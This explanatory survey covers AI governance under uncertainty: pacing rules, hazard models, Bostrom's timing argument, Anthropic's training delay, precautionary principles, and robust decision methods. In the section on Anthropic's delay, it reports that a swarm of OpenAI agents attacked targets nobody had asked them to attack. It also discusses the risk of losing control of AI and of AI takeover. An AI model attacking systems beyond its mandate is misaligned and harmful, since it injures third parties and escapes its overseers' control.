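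How much this matters depends on how similar successive generations of AI are. If each generation brings a fresh 20% risk, the estimated risk never falls. In that case, about 30% of sectors should never adopt the new technology if it improves by 2.6% a year, and about 90% should never adopt it if it improves by 3.8%. If lessons carry over from one generation to the next, for example because the same safeguards keep working, the estimated risk can fall as the model describes. Researchers can test whether lessons carry over by seeing if results from one generation predict the behaviour of the next.

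Learning might also be much quicker. If a coming disaster would become apparent within two years on average instead of 20, full adoption should take about 12 years in the slower case and 13 in the faster one. Both delays are still long compared with forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers in 2027. But the same change makes the immediate danger ten times greater, because the model uses one number for both the speed of learning and the arrival rate of the disaster. Ideally, better testing would separate the two by finding a harm long before it happens.

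Waiting for information about a single model is more likely to take months than decades, and a short wait can be worthwhile even if the test isn't very good. If, in the earlier example with irreversible adoption, a six-month delay comes before two years of use, the delay gives up a quarter as much benefit as those two years would bring. Ignoring discounting, the delay is worthwhile if researchers have more than a 12.5% chance of detecting a harm that exists. If a newer model will replace this one after six months of use, the chance has to exceed 50%.

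## Limits on the speed of AI development

A government that delays one AI model for six months will face the same decision when the next model arrives. It could instead set a pace for the whole industry by limiting how far developers may advance in a given period and changing the limit as it learns more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting such a pace, but did not say what the pace should be.

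### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a company that may understand its technology better than the regulator does. In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. In each period the company chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology, and it can never scale back. The company and the regulator both learn by doing, as in Gans's model, and by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's.

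The regulator first works out what it would do if it ran the company itself, using only what it knows. The scale it would choose becomes the cap *c*ₜ, and the company may choose any scale up to it:

*x*ₜ ≤ *c*ₜ.

Suppose a regulator, if it ran the company, would use 30 units of computing power this year. Next year it would use 100 if safety tests went well and 30 if they went badly. The speed limit is set at these amounts. A company that has privately found a danger can still use only 10.

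Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case for society than the speed limit. The regulator does not know what the company has learned in private, or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's, so each policy is judged by the combination of the two that would turn out worst for society. If the company knows nothing extra and goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator could have achieved alone. If the company goes slower, it does so because of what it knows or expects to find out, and society does at least as well. A tax might work better on a particular company, but the regulator could not be sure that it was dealing with that company.

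The rule is also *time-consistent*, which means that the regulator would never gain by switching to another policy. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other rule has both properties. Time consistency matters because a company may expect a regulator to give in once the company has spent billions on a new system. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so a new government with different priorities could still raise the cap.

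The regulator in the model has a great deal of power and knowledge. It can observe the company's scale and stop it from exceeding the cap. It knows how much good or harm the technology would do at each scale if it turned out to be good or bad, and it starts with the same estimate of the danger as the company. The company must lose something from a bad technology, though possibly less than society does, so the result does not cover a company that would knowingly profit from harm. The model includes only one company and no foreign rival. The theorem describes the form of a good rule but not the level of the cap, so two regulators who disagreed about the danger would set different caps.

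### Four rules for slowing the leading companies

The AI Futures Project has suggested some numbers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options.

| Rule | Example | What auditors would have to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Whether anyone is training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its computing power |
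| Only older models for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous each company's work is |

They would start with the pause as a stopgap, move to one of the two middle rules, and work towards the limit on risk. That limit would be the best of the four if assessors could apply it well, because a company could then advance whenever it had strong evidence of safety. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient. But nobody can directly measure a 1% monthly risk, and a careless or ill-intentioned government could abuse a rule that depends on subjective judgments.

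Rules about computing power are cruder but easier to check. A company could still describe ordinary research on stronger models as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish nearly all the research done with the computing power set aside for safety, which would leave them little to gain from mislabelling other work.

### Hazard from running a model and from building a stronger one

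Slowing down does not automatically make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) explains why by separating two kinds of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, and it adds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It adds up with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

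Slower development spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the total state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged. It makes AI safer only if researchers use the extra time to reduce the danger. In Gan's main scenario, minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, whereas probabilities do not. If the hazards over some period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

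*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability means that e^(−*H*) is a quarter, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving the hazard in every month would lower *H* to about 0.693 and the probability to 50%, not to 37.5%.

Gan uses this to value a month's delay. Let *A* be the hazard still ahead, *m* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *w* the monthly hazard of running the current model while everyone waits. If development afterwards continues as it would have done anyway, a short delay lowers the total hazard at a monthly rate of

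*mA* − *w*.

At the start of Gan's scenario, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Waiting adds little risk then because the current model is not very dangerous, and nearly all the danger that research could reduce is still to come. Sixteen months later, the value is negative because the current model is itself dangerous and little future danger remains for new research to prevent.

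### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to avoid delaying development so long that a rival takes the lead. Gan examines when it can keep both promises. The scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during that time, and that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up. Development can therefore last at most 30 months. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

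Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. In Gan's baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months even when safety research gets all of the computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. A plan can therefore meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the baseline (17.2 divided by 30).

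In one plan that can work, the developer makes no stronger models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. The developer then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Because the supply of computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, research on stronger models needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the developer can put the rest into safety.

| Plan | Safety productivity it requires | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years | Customer services lost over two years |
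| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | – | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 69% of baseline | 8% | 13% | All |
| The cheapest plan of this type if productivity is at least the baseline | 100% of baseline | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The 8% in the middle row is based on safety research being only 69% as productive as the baseline, while the 75% is based on baseline productivity. At the lower productivity, developing AI at full speed would carry a risk of about 88%. At the baseline, the plan in the middle row would leave a risk of 2%.

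The harm to customers is also worse than a 13% loss sounds, because they would get no AI services from the developer for 30 months. The five-year loss looks small because services after that period would be so much more valuable than the ones customers missed. Those later gains would do little for a hospital that already depended on the models, and a government would struggle to keep such a policy in place for two and a half years.

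All of these results depend on forecasters' judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of research at the developer's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this figure from the AI Futures Project's opinion that strict risk regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treats that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The scenario therefore cannot be evidence that safety research works, because its baseline already assumes that it does.

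The answer changes a lot if that opinion is wrong. Gan also simulates a developer that slows down only as much as the ceiling requires. At the baseline, the slowdown uses up the whole 12-month lead over the rival. It takes 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. The plans in the table also depend on what researchers learn from early models remaining useful for later ones. However, the 75% risk assumed at full speed is far above the 5% or 10% that AI researchers typically give in surveys. If that risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17 months to about six.

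A monthly ceiling also gives weaker protection than it appears to. If the hazard stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Even the AI Futures Project's 1% a month would add up to 59% for three companies over the same period. The plans in the table have a much lower chance of catastrophe because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on the total hazard would restrict the probability directly.

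### The people who die while waiting

Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it in years of life. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. If it could prevent all of them, about 7 million people would die because of a six-week delay and 62 million because of a one-year delay. Bostrom therefore compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

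Bostrom considers only people who are alive today and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. As in Jones's calculations, longer lives can justify a much larger risk than higher output can. At these limits, life expectancy is the same whether superintelligence is launched now or never, so they do not show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it.

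Bostrom's fuller models include the option of waiting while safety research makes a launch less dangerous, though people die in the meantime. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting is usually not worthwhile if it barely improves. The longest waits come at rates of improvement in between, and most of the delays are shorter than ten years. Old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

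The simple version of the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years of life left, which together imply that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile in the model if it lowers that risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. At the actual death rate, a reduction of about half a point would be enough. The error matters less for a delay of several decades, because most people alive today would grow old during it.

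Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing a very capable system quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could experiment on the system itself, and Bostrom expects them to make the fastest progress in the first weeks or months. In his models, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. Developers should also base the length of the pause on test results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

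In Gan's baseline, by contrast, the best time for a one-year pause is at the start. Gan also tried a version in which, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early becomes useless. The best time to begin the pause then moves to the ninth month. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 points from pausing immediately.

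Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out of its calculation. The online version opens with a warning that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. If future people count, extinction is a much greater loss than the deaths during a delay. But McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay can increase the risk of extinction too, because it would prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that superintelligence might protect against.

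Whether this objection succeeds depends on how large these other risks are. Toby Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% per century. If that risk were spread evenly, a year's delay would add about 0.03 percentage points. This would outweigh a year of safety research only if the research achieved very little.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two for safety research could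 now greatly reduce the risk.

In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. A government agency could extend the wait. He also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

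The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how long such measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks but continued the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

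| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait with each new model | 2–4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait with each new model | 2–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for research on stronger models, from January 2027 | About a year |

The lower figure for the waiting periods is the delay until AI fully automates AI research, and the higher is the delay until it can do nearly all white-collar work. The waiting periods slow development more than the six-week delay does because they apply again with each generation of models, but they still fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Their result is close to Lifland's,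 but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The cap in the last row comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

Anthropic's actions may have benefits beyond the days of delay. Better security could stop a rival from stealing the model, which the forecast does not quantify. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is much less impressed and compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

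A voluntary slowdown also leaves the decision to a company with a large financial interest in it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. A leading company can benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, even if its concern about safety is sincere. OpenAI has its own commercial reasons to object to Anthropic setting the pace, but in *A blueprint for a federal framework* it makes a reasonable case that democratic governments should decide the pace rather than any one company.

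### Rivals who do not slow down

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose customers to OpenAI, while the most dangerous systems, which are several generations away, arrive almost on schedule. A company that slows down alone can therefore lose a lot of business for a small gain in safety.

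A national speed limit would solve part of this problem by applying to every American company at once. Companies could also agree on a pace among themselves, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Neither approach would bind developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

The length of a country's lead over its rivals largely determines how much safety it can gain by slowing down on its own. Gan's scenario assumes a one-year lead. With a six-month lead, the plan that starts with safety research would need that research to be at least 91% as productive as the baseline, instead of 69%. The government would then have to be much more confident about the productivity of that research, which nobody has measured.

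The lead is not entirely fixed, however. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and they may also steal algorithms or the models themselves. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because there would be less to copy. The effect would be stronger if American companies also improved their security, and weaker if Chinese developers could make most of the same advances without help.

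Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from this rivalry. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. A lead of several months might be enough if researchers need only a little more time, but Lifland thinks they need many years, which no country can gain by itself.

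The end of an international agreement could also be dangerous, because developers might advance extremely fast if computing power had kept growing while they were not allowed to use it. Gan finds that a developer that resumes with more computing power can be safer, because it spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. But this finding assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger in each month. If haste made researchers careless, the danger could grow much faster than the speed.

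Gan's estimates also leave out any danger from the rival's own models. If a less careful developer abroad would build the same systems a year later, reducing the risk at home to 8% would not reduce the world's risk to 8%, unless the leader could share its safety methods or use its own AI to defend against the rival's.

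## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are unknown

Capping the speed of AI development and applying the break-even rule both require an estimate of the danger. The p(doom) estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected range from less than 0.01% to more than 95%, and may be too far apart to combine. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 47.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives 4.2%. Neither number is close to what the experts who gave those extremes believe, and a government might easily allow something at a 4.2% risk that it would ban at 47.5%.

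Other methods don't start with a probability. The simplest is to decide in advance who has to prove their case.

### The burden of proof

Under the *precautionary principle*, which comes mostly from environmental policy, governments should guard against a harm before science has proved that it will happen. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein counted at least twenty incompatible definitions of the principle. The entry *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two well-known ones. The weaker comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under this definition, where damage may be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures.

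The stronger version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Under it, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established how it causes harm. *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, explains that this version applies even if the possible damage is neither serious nor irreversible, and that it moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead with the activity. Its supporters think this is fair because a company that builds a new technology profits from it and knows the most about it, while the public bears much of the harm.

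The opposite default is *permissionless innovation*, a term that the American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. Under this default, companies are free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Courts, existing laws, competitors and users can deal with problems as they appear. Thierer argues that designing policy around worst cases will prevent the best outcomes, because people discover many of a technology's uses only by experimenting with it.

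*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the history that each side cites in debates about AI. Advocates of a hands-off approach point to the 1990s, when American policy shielded the internet from regulation and online commerce grew. Advocates of precaution point to social media and blame liability protections and a lack of regulation for worse mental health and weaker democracies. Both sides are partly describing the effects of the same laws, so the history doesn't settle which default is better.

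Both defaults have limits. Thierer accepts restrictions when there is strong evidence of harm, and the Rio version requires only cost-effective measures. The two defaults differ most when evidence is missing. Neither developers nor critics can prove whether a far more capable future model will be safe or dangerous, so whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose.

### Whether precaution forbids every option

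The best-known objection to the strong version is in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which calls it "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a hospital's new AI system for diagnosing cancer might harm patients it misdiagnoses, but waiting for proof of safety might harm patients it would have saved. The strong version forbids both choices, so it seems to give an answer only to someone who overlooks one of the two risks.

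The weak version avoids this problem, but it only removes one excuse for delay. It does not specify which precaution a government should take or how much it should spend. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel describes the critics' charge as a dilemma in which the principle is either vacuous or irrational. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* distinguishes versions of the principle about beliefs from versions about actions. Some versions avoid the dilemma because they concern only beliefs. An official could, for example, treat an ambiguous test result as a sign of danger and still weigh the costs before acting.

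Defenders of precaution can also reply by limiting the strong duty to irreversible catastrophes. Delaying the cancer system would cause deaths but would not threaten civilisation, so a principle reserved for catastrophes would not forbid the delay. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed a version of this reply in 2006, using conditions from John Rawls. In his version, a government should guard against the worst outcome if it has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about the gains it would give up, and faces riskier options that could end in outcomes nobody could accept. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters. Sunstein has himself defended a special principle for catastrophic harms.

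Decisions about advanced AI often fail these conditions. The gains could include cures for major diseases, which few people would call unimportant. Each option could also end in catastrophe. Going ahead might lead to a loss of control, while holding back might give a dictatorship decisive military power or leave the world without a defence against an engineered pandemic. Sunstein's objection then applies again, unless one of these threats is much more plausible than the others, and judging that takes at least a rough idea of their probabilities. The reply is more convincing for narrow measures that give up little, such as waiting for specialists to test a model that may help people design pathogens before releasing it to the public.

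### Maximin and minimax regret

Gardiner proposes a restricted form of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances.

This table shows the net benefit to society of three policies if AI proves benign and if it proves dangerous. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

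| Policy | AI proves benign | AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new rules | 100 | −200 | 180 |
| Preparation | 95 | −60 | 40 |
| Licensing | 30 | −20 | 70 |

Under maximin, a government would choose licensing, because its worst outcome is −20, compared with −60 for preparation and −200 for no new rules. Under minimax regret, it would choose preparation. Preparation would leave society 40 worse off than licensing if AI proves dangerous, and only 5 worse off than the best policy if AI proves benign, whereas licensing could leave society 70 worse off than the best policy.

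If the government had a probability of danger, it could compare expected values instead. Having no new rules is best if that probability is below 3.4%, preparation is best from 3.4% to 62%, and licensing is best above 62%. The two ways of averaging the extreme estimates gave 4.2% and 47.5%. Preparation is best at both figures, so the disagreement between the experts doesn't matter much in this case.

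That result depends on preparation working well. If preparation would yield −150 instead of −60 when AI is dangerous, its largest regret rises to 130 and licensing becomes the minimax regret choice. Expected value then favours preparation only if the probability that AI is dangerous is between 9% and 33%, so it favours no new rules at the 4.2% average and licensing at the 47.5% average. Minimax regret does not always favour the moderate option, and a government that uses it still needs to know how well its policies work. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, preparation has the smallest maximum regret only if its bad outcome is better than −90, which means it must avoid at least 61% of the damage that licensing would avoid.

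Following maximin can mean accepting a large loss for a tiny gain. If licensing yielded −59 in the dangerous case instead of −20, a government following maximin would still choose it over preparation, giving up 65 if AI proved benign to gain 1 if it proved dangerous. Gardiner's second condition excludes this case, because the government should not ignore a loss of 65.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose the government also considers a long pause, which would yield −40 if AI were benign and 20 if it were dangerous, because researchers would use the time to make it safe. The pause has a largest regret of 140, so it isn't chosen. But it raises the best available outcome in the dangerous case from −20 to 20, which increases preparation's largest regret to 80. Licensing's stays at 70, so licensing is now chosen, although nobody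 has learned anything about AI, preparation or licensing. An adviser could exploit this by controlling which options the minister sees.

Both rules also need a list of possible futures and a payoff for each policy in each one. Under deep uncertainty, people dispute the list and the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* tests policies against thousands of possible futures. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they usually predict the future first and then look for the policy that suits it best. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computers to reach better decisions rather than better predictions. The method also has a political advantage, since people who reject a forecast are likely to reject a policy that depends on it. *Decision Making under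 Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that predictions can undermine trust when conditions are deeply uncertain.

The Colorado River study of 2010–2012 is one of the largest uses of the method. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's large dams, began exploring such methods in that study because nobody could predict how much water there would be or how much people would need.

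The people affected first agree on what to measure, which policies to consider, what is uncertain, and which model connects them. On the Colorado River, one goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. The policies included saving water on farms and in cities, reusing wastewater, and removing salt from seawater.

Analysts then simulate each policy in a wide range of futures. The Colorado team combined many projections of the river's flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This produced 23,508 futures, which the Bureau's river model simulated month by month to 2060.

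A computer then searches the failures for conditions they share. Under existing management, the southern states were at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. Planners could now discuss a specific danger without agreeing on how likely it was.

The last steps are to compare the policies' trade-offs, improve the policies, and repeat the tests. In futures where the water supply declined, the packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well.

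Under the adaptive packages, managers would start a new project only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set threshold. A later analysis compared this approach with keeping the existing system and with building every project regardless of conditions. It measured regret by how much more water managers would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping the existing system did badly in dry futures, and building everything did badly in wet ones because it provided more water than anyone needed. The adaptive strategies were better balanced, though none removed all regret.

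The states and the Bureau then developed the options with the least regret. This is good evidence that the method can help people with conflicting forecasts agree on first steps, but much weaker evidence that the river is better off than it would have been under ordinary planning. In many of the simulated futures, none of the packages was enough. By 2022, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* was describing the continuing drought as unexpectedly severe and long.

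Nobody has yet done for AI policy what the Colorado team did for the river. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for trying but is only a proposal. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) borrows ideas about deep uncertainty from climate policy, finance and public health. It recommends that governments have the resources to act early and scale up their response, that rules change quickly as conditions do, and that risk thresholds allow for the unpredictable behaviour of complex systems. These aims are sensible, but they don't tell a government which policies would work in which futures.

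The main obstacle is building a reliable model of AI's effects on society. The Bureau could simulate dams and reservoirs, whose behaviour engineers understand well, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, no model with validated parameters links an AI system's technical abilities to those effects. A simulation of 20,000 AI futures would mostly show what follows from its designers' assumptions. It could still be worth doing if it showed which assumptions decide the result. For the payoff table, for instance, a government would learn more from studying how much preparation reduces the damage than from another estimate of the chance of danger.

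### Adaptive pathways

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related method for decisions a government makes in sequence. They illustrated it with a water management plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government's Delta Programme has since adopted the method.

Planners first define success, then work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop achieving it, which they call an *adaptation tipping point*. For example, one flood defence might be adequate until the sea has risen by one metre, and a larger one until it has risen by two. Planners can establish this without knowing when the sea will rise that far. They use climate scenarios only afterwards, to estimate the earliest and latest dates at which each defence might fail.

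The planners do the same for every alternative policy and map the possible sequences, a little like the lines on a subway map. Some routes are dead ends. For example, building homes on the only land suitable for a future barrier would rule the barrier out. The planners choose a first step that meets today's needs and leaves good routes open. They also decide what to monitor and which readings should prompt the next step.

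The warning has to come early enough for the next policy to be working before the present one fails. Haasnoot and colleagues found that the most obvious indicators can be poor at giving early warning. Damage from extreme floods is closely tied to what planners care about, but such floods are too rare to reveal a trend in time. A less dramatic measurement, such as average river flow, may give a better warning.

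London's flood defences follow a similar approach. The plan for the Thames Estuary benefits 1.42 million people and covers homes worth £321 billion. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check sea level, population, the state of the defences and other indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. In the review published in 2021, they found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster.

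The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* then brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040, while keeping every option open until then. Whichever option the government chooses must be in place by 2070. Officials have therefore shown that they will revise dates when the evidence changes, but they have yet to face the hardest test, which is paying for a new barrier.

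A government could map AI policies in the same way. Voluntary testing might be adequate while models give little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but inadequate once they can guide a beginner through the work. If a licensing system took three years to set up, officials would have to start three years before models reached that point. Timing this is much harder than it is for the Thames, because sea level changes slowly and has a long record, whereas AI can gain an important ability between one model and the next. Sarma and colleagues think that even yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

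### RAND's advice for uncertain timelines

Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do. They rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signs of where AI is heading, and predictions of a particular year as weak ones, because nobody who makes them has a track record on that question. They think one reason officials ignore forecasts is that knowing an event has a 20% chance is of little use without knowing how a policy would change that chance. They suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a given investment or treaty would affect when AGI arrives.

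They then divide policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise, testing, monitoring and forums for international coordination would be useful whenever AGI arrived, even if it came from a different kind of technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Governments should fund the first group whatever they believe about when AGI will arrive. For the second group, they should state their assumption about timing and what would make them reconsider it. This advice is close to what others call *radical optionality*, which means building the capacity to act while leaving the decision open.

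RAND suggests reconsidering policy if, for example, AI completes software projects that take several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues think such events should prompt a new assessment, and they doubt that governments should commit to an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and surpassed tests that their designers expected to last for years, but none of these achievements on its own changed policy dramatically.

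Out of the same caution, they distrust the argument that preparing too little for AGI is a far worse error than preparing too much. They object that it sets no limit on the spending it can justify, and that the comparison is biased. If a government fails to prepare and something goes wrong, everyone can see the failure, whereas the losses from too much caution are spread out, slow to appear and hard to trace.

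Yet they use the argument themselves on security. They write that governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a country unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too soon. This may be less inconsistent than it looks. If AI proves benign, the regret in the payoff table is only 5 for preparation, which includes testing facilities, but 70 for licensing.

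The study relies on its researchers' judgment about which investments are robust. They did not test the investments in simulated futures, as the Colorado team did, and they give no figures for how much a government should spend. (Large language models wrote most of the first draft, with RAND's staff directing, checking and revising it.) Their advice is a reasonable starting list, but it would need a budget and some stress tests before a finance ministry could use it to choose between, say, a larger testing institute and more safety research.

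### Foresight and public deliberation

Governments also use *foresight*, a looser set of methods in which experts describe possible futures and look for risks and opportunities that officials have missed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set up an expert group on AI futures for this purpose. Its 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, listed ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies as priorities. The benefits included faster scientific progress, and the risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks and concentrated power. The policies included clearer liability rules and "red lines" that AI developers must not cross.

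A list like this helps a ministry that has thought only about the AI products already on sale. It doesn't show what to do when two priorities conflict, such as when a red line would slow science. The OECD's report collects expert judgment and doesn't measure whether governments that use foresight make better decisions.

Some conflicts would remain even if experts agreed on every forecast, because people value the outcomes differently. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a framework for structured public discussion of such cases. Fourie thinks AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, concentrates on risks and lacks a good way to consider benefits. The framework is meant to fill this gap and supplement risk assessments.

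The process has three stages. In the first, policymakers and representatives of the other groups set the scope, the deadline, the standards of evidence and a rule for making decisions when they can't agree. In the second, a wider group discusses a particular AI system. This group includes the system's developers, independent experts, anyone affected by the system who answers an open invitation, and interpreters who explain technical points and help affected people express their views.

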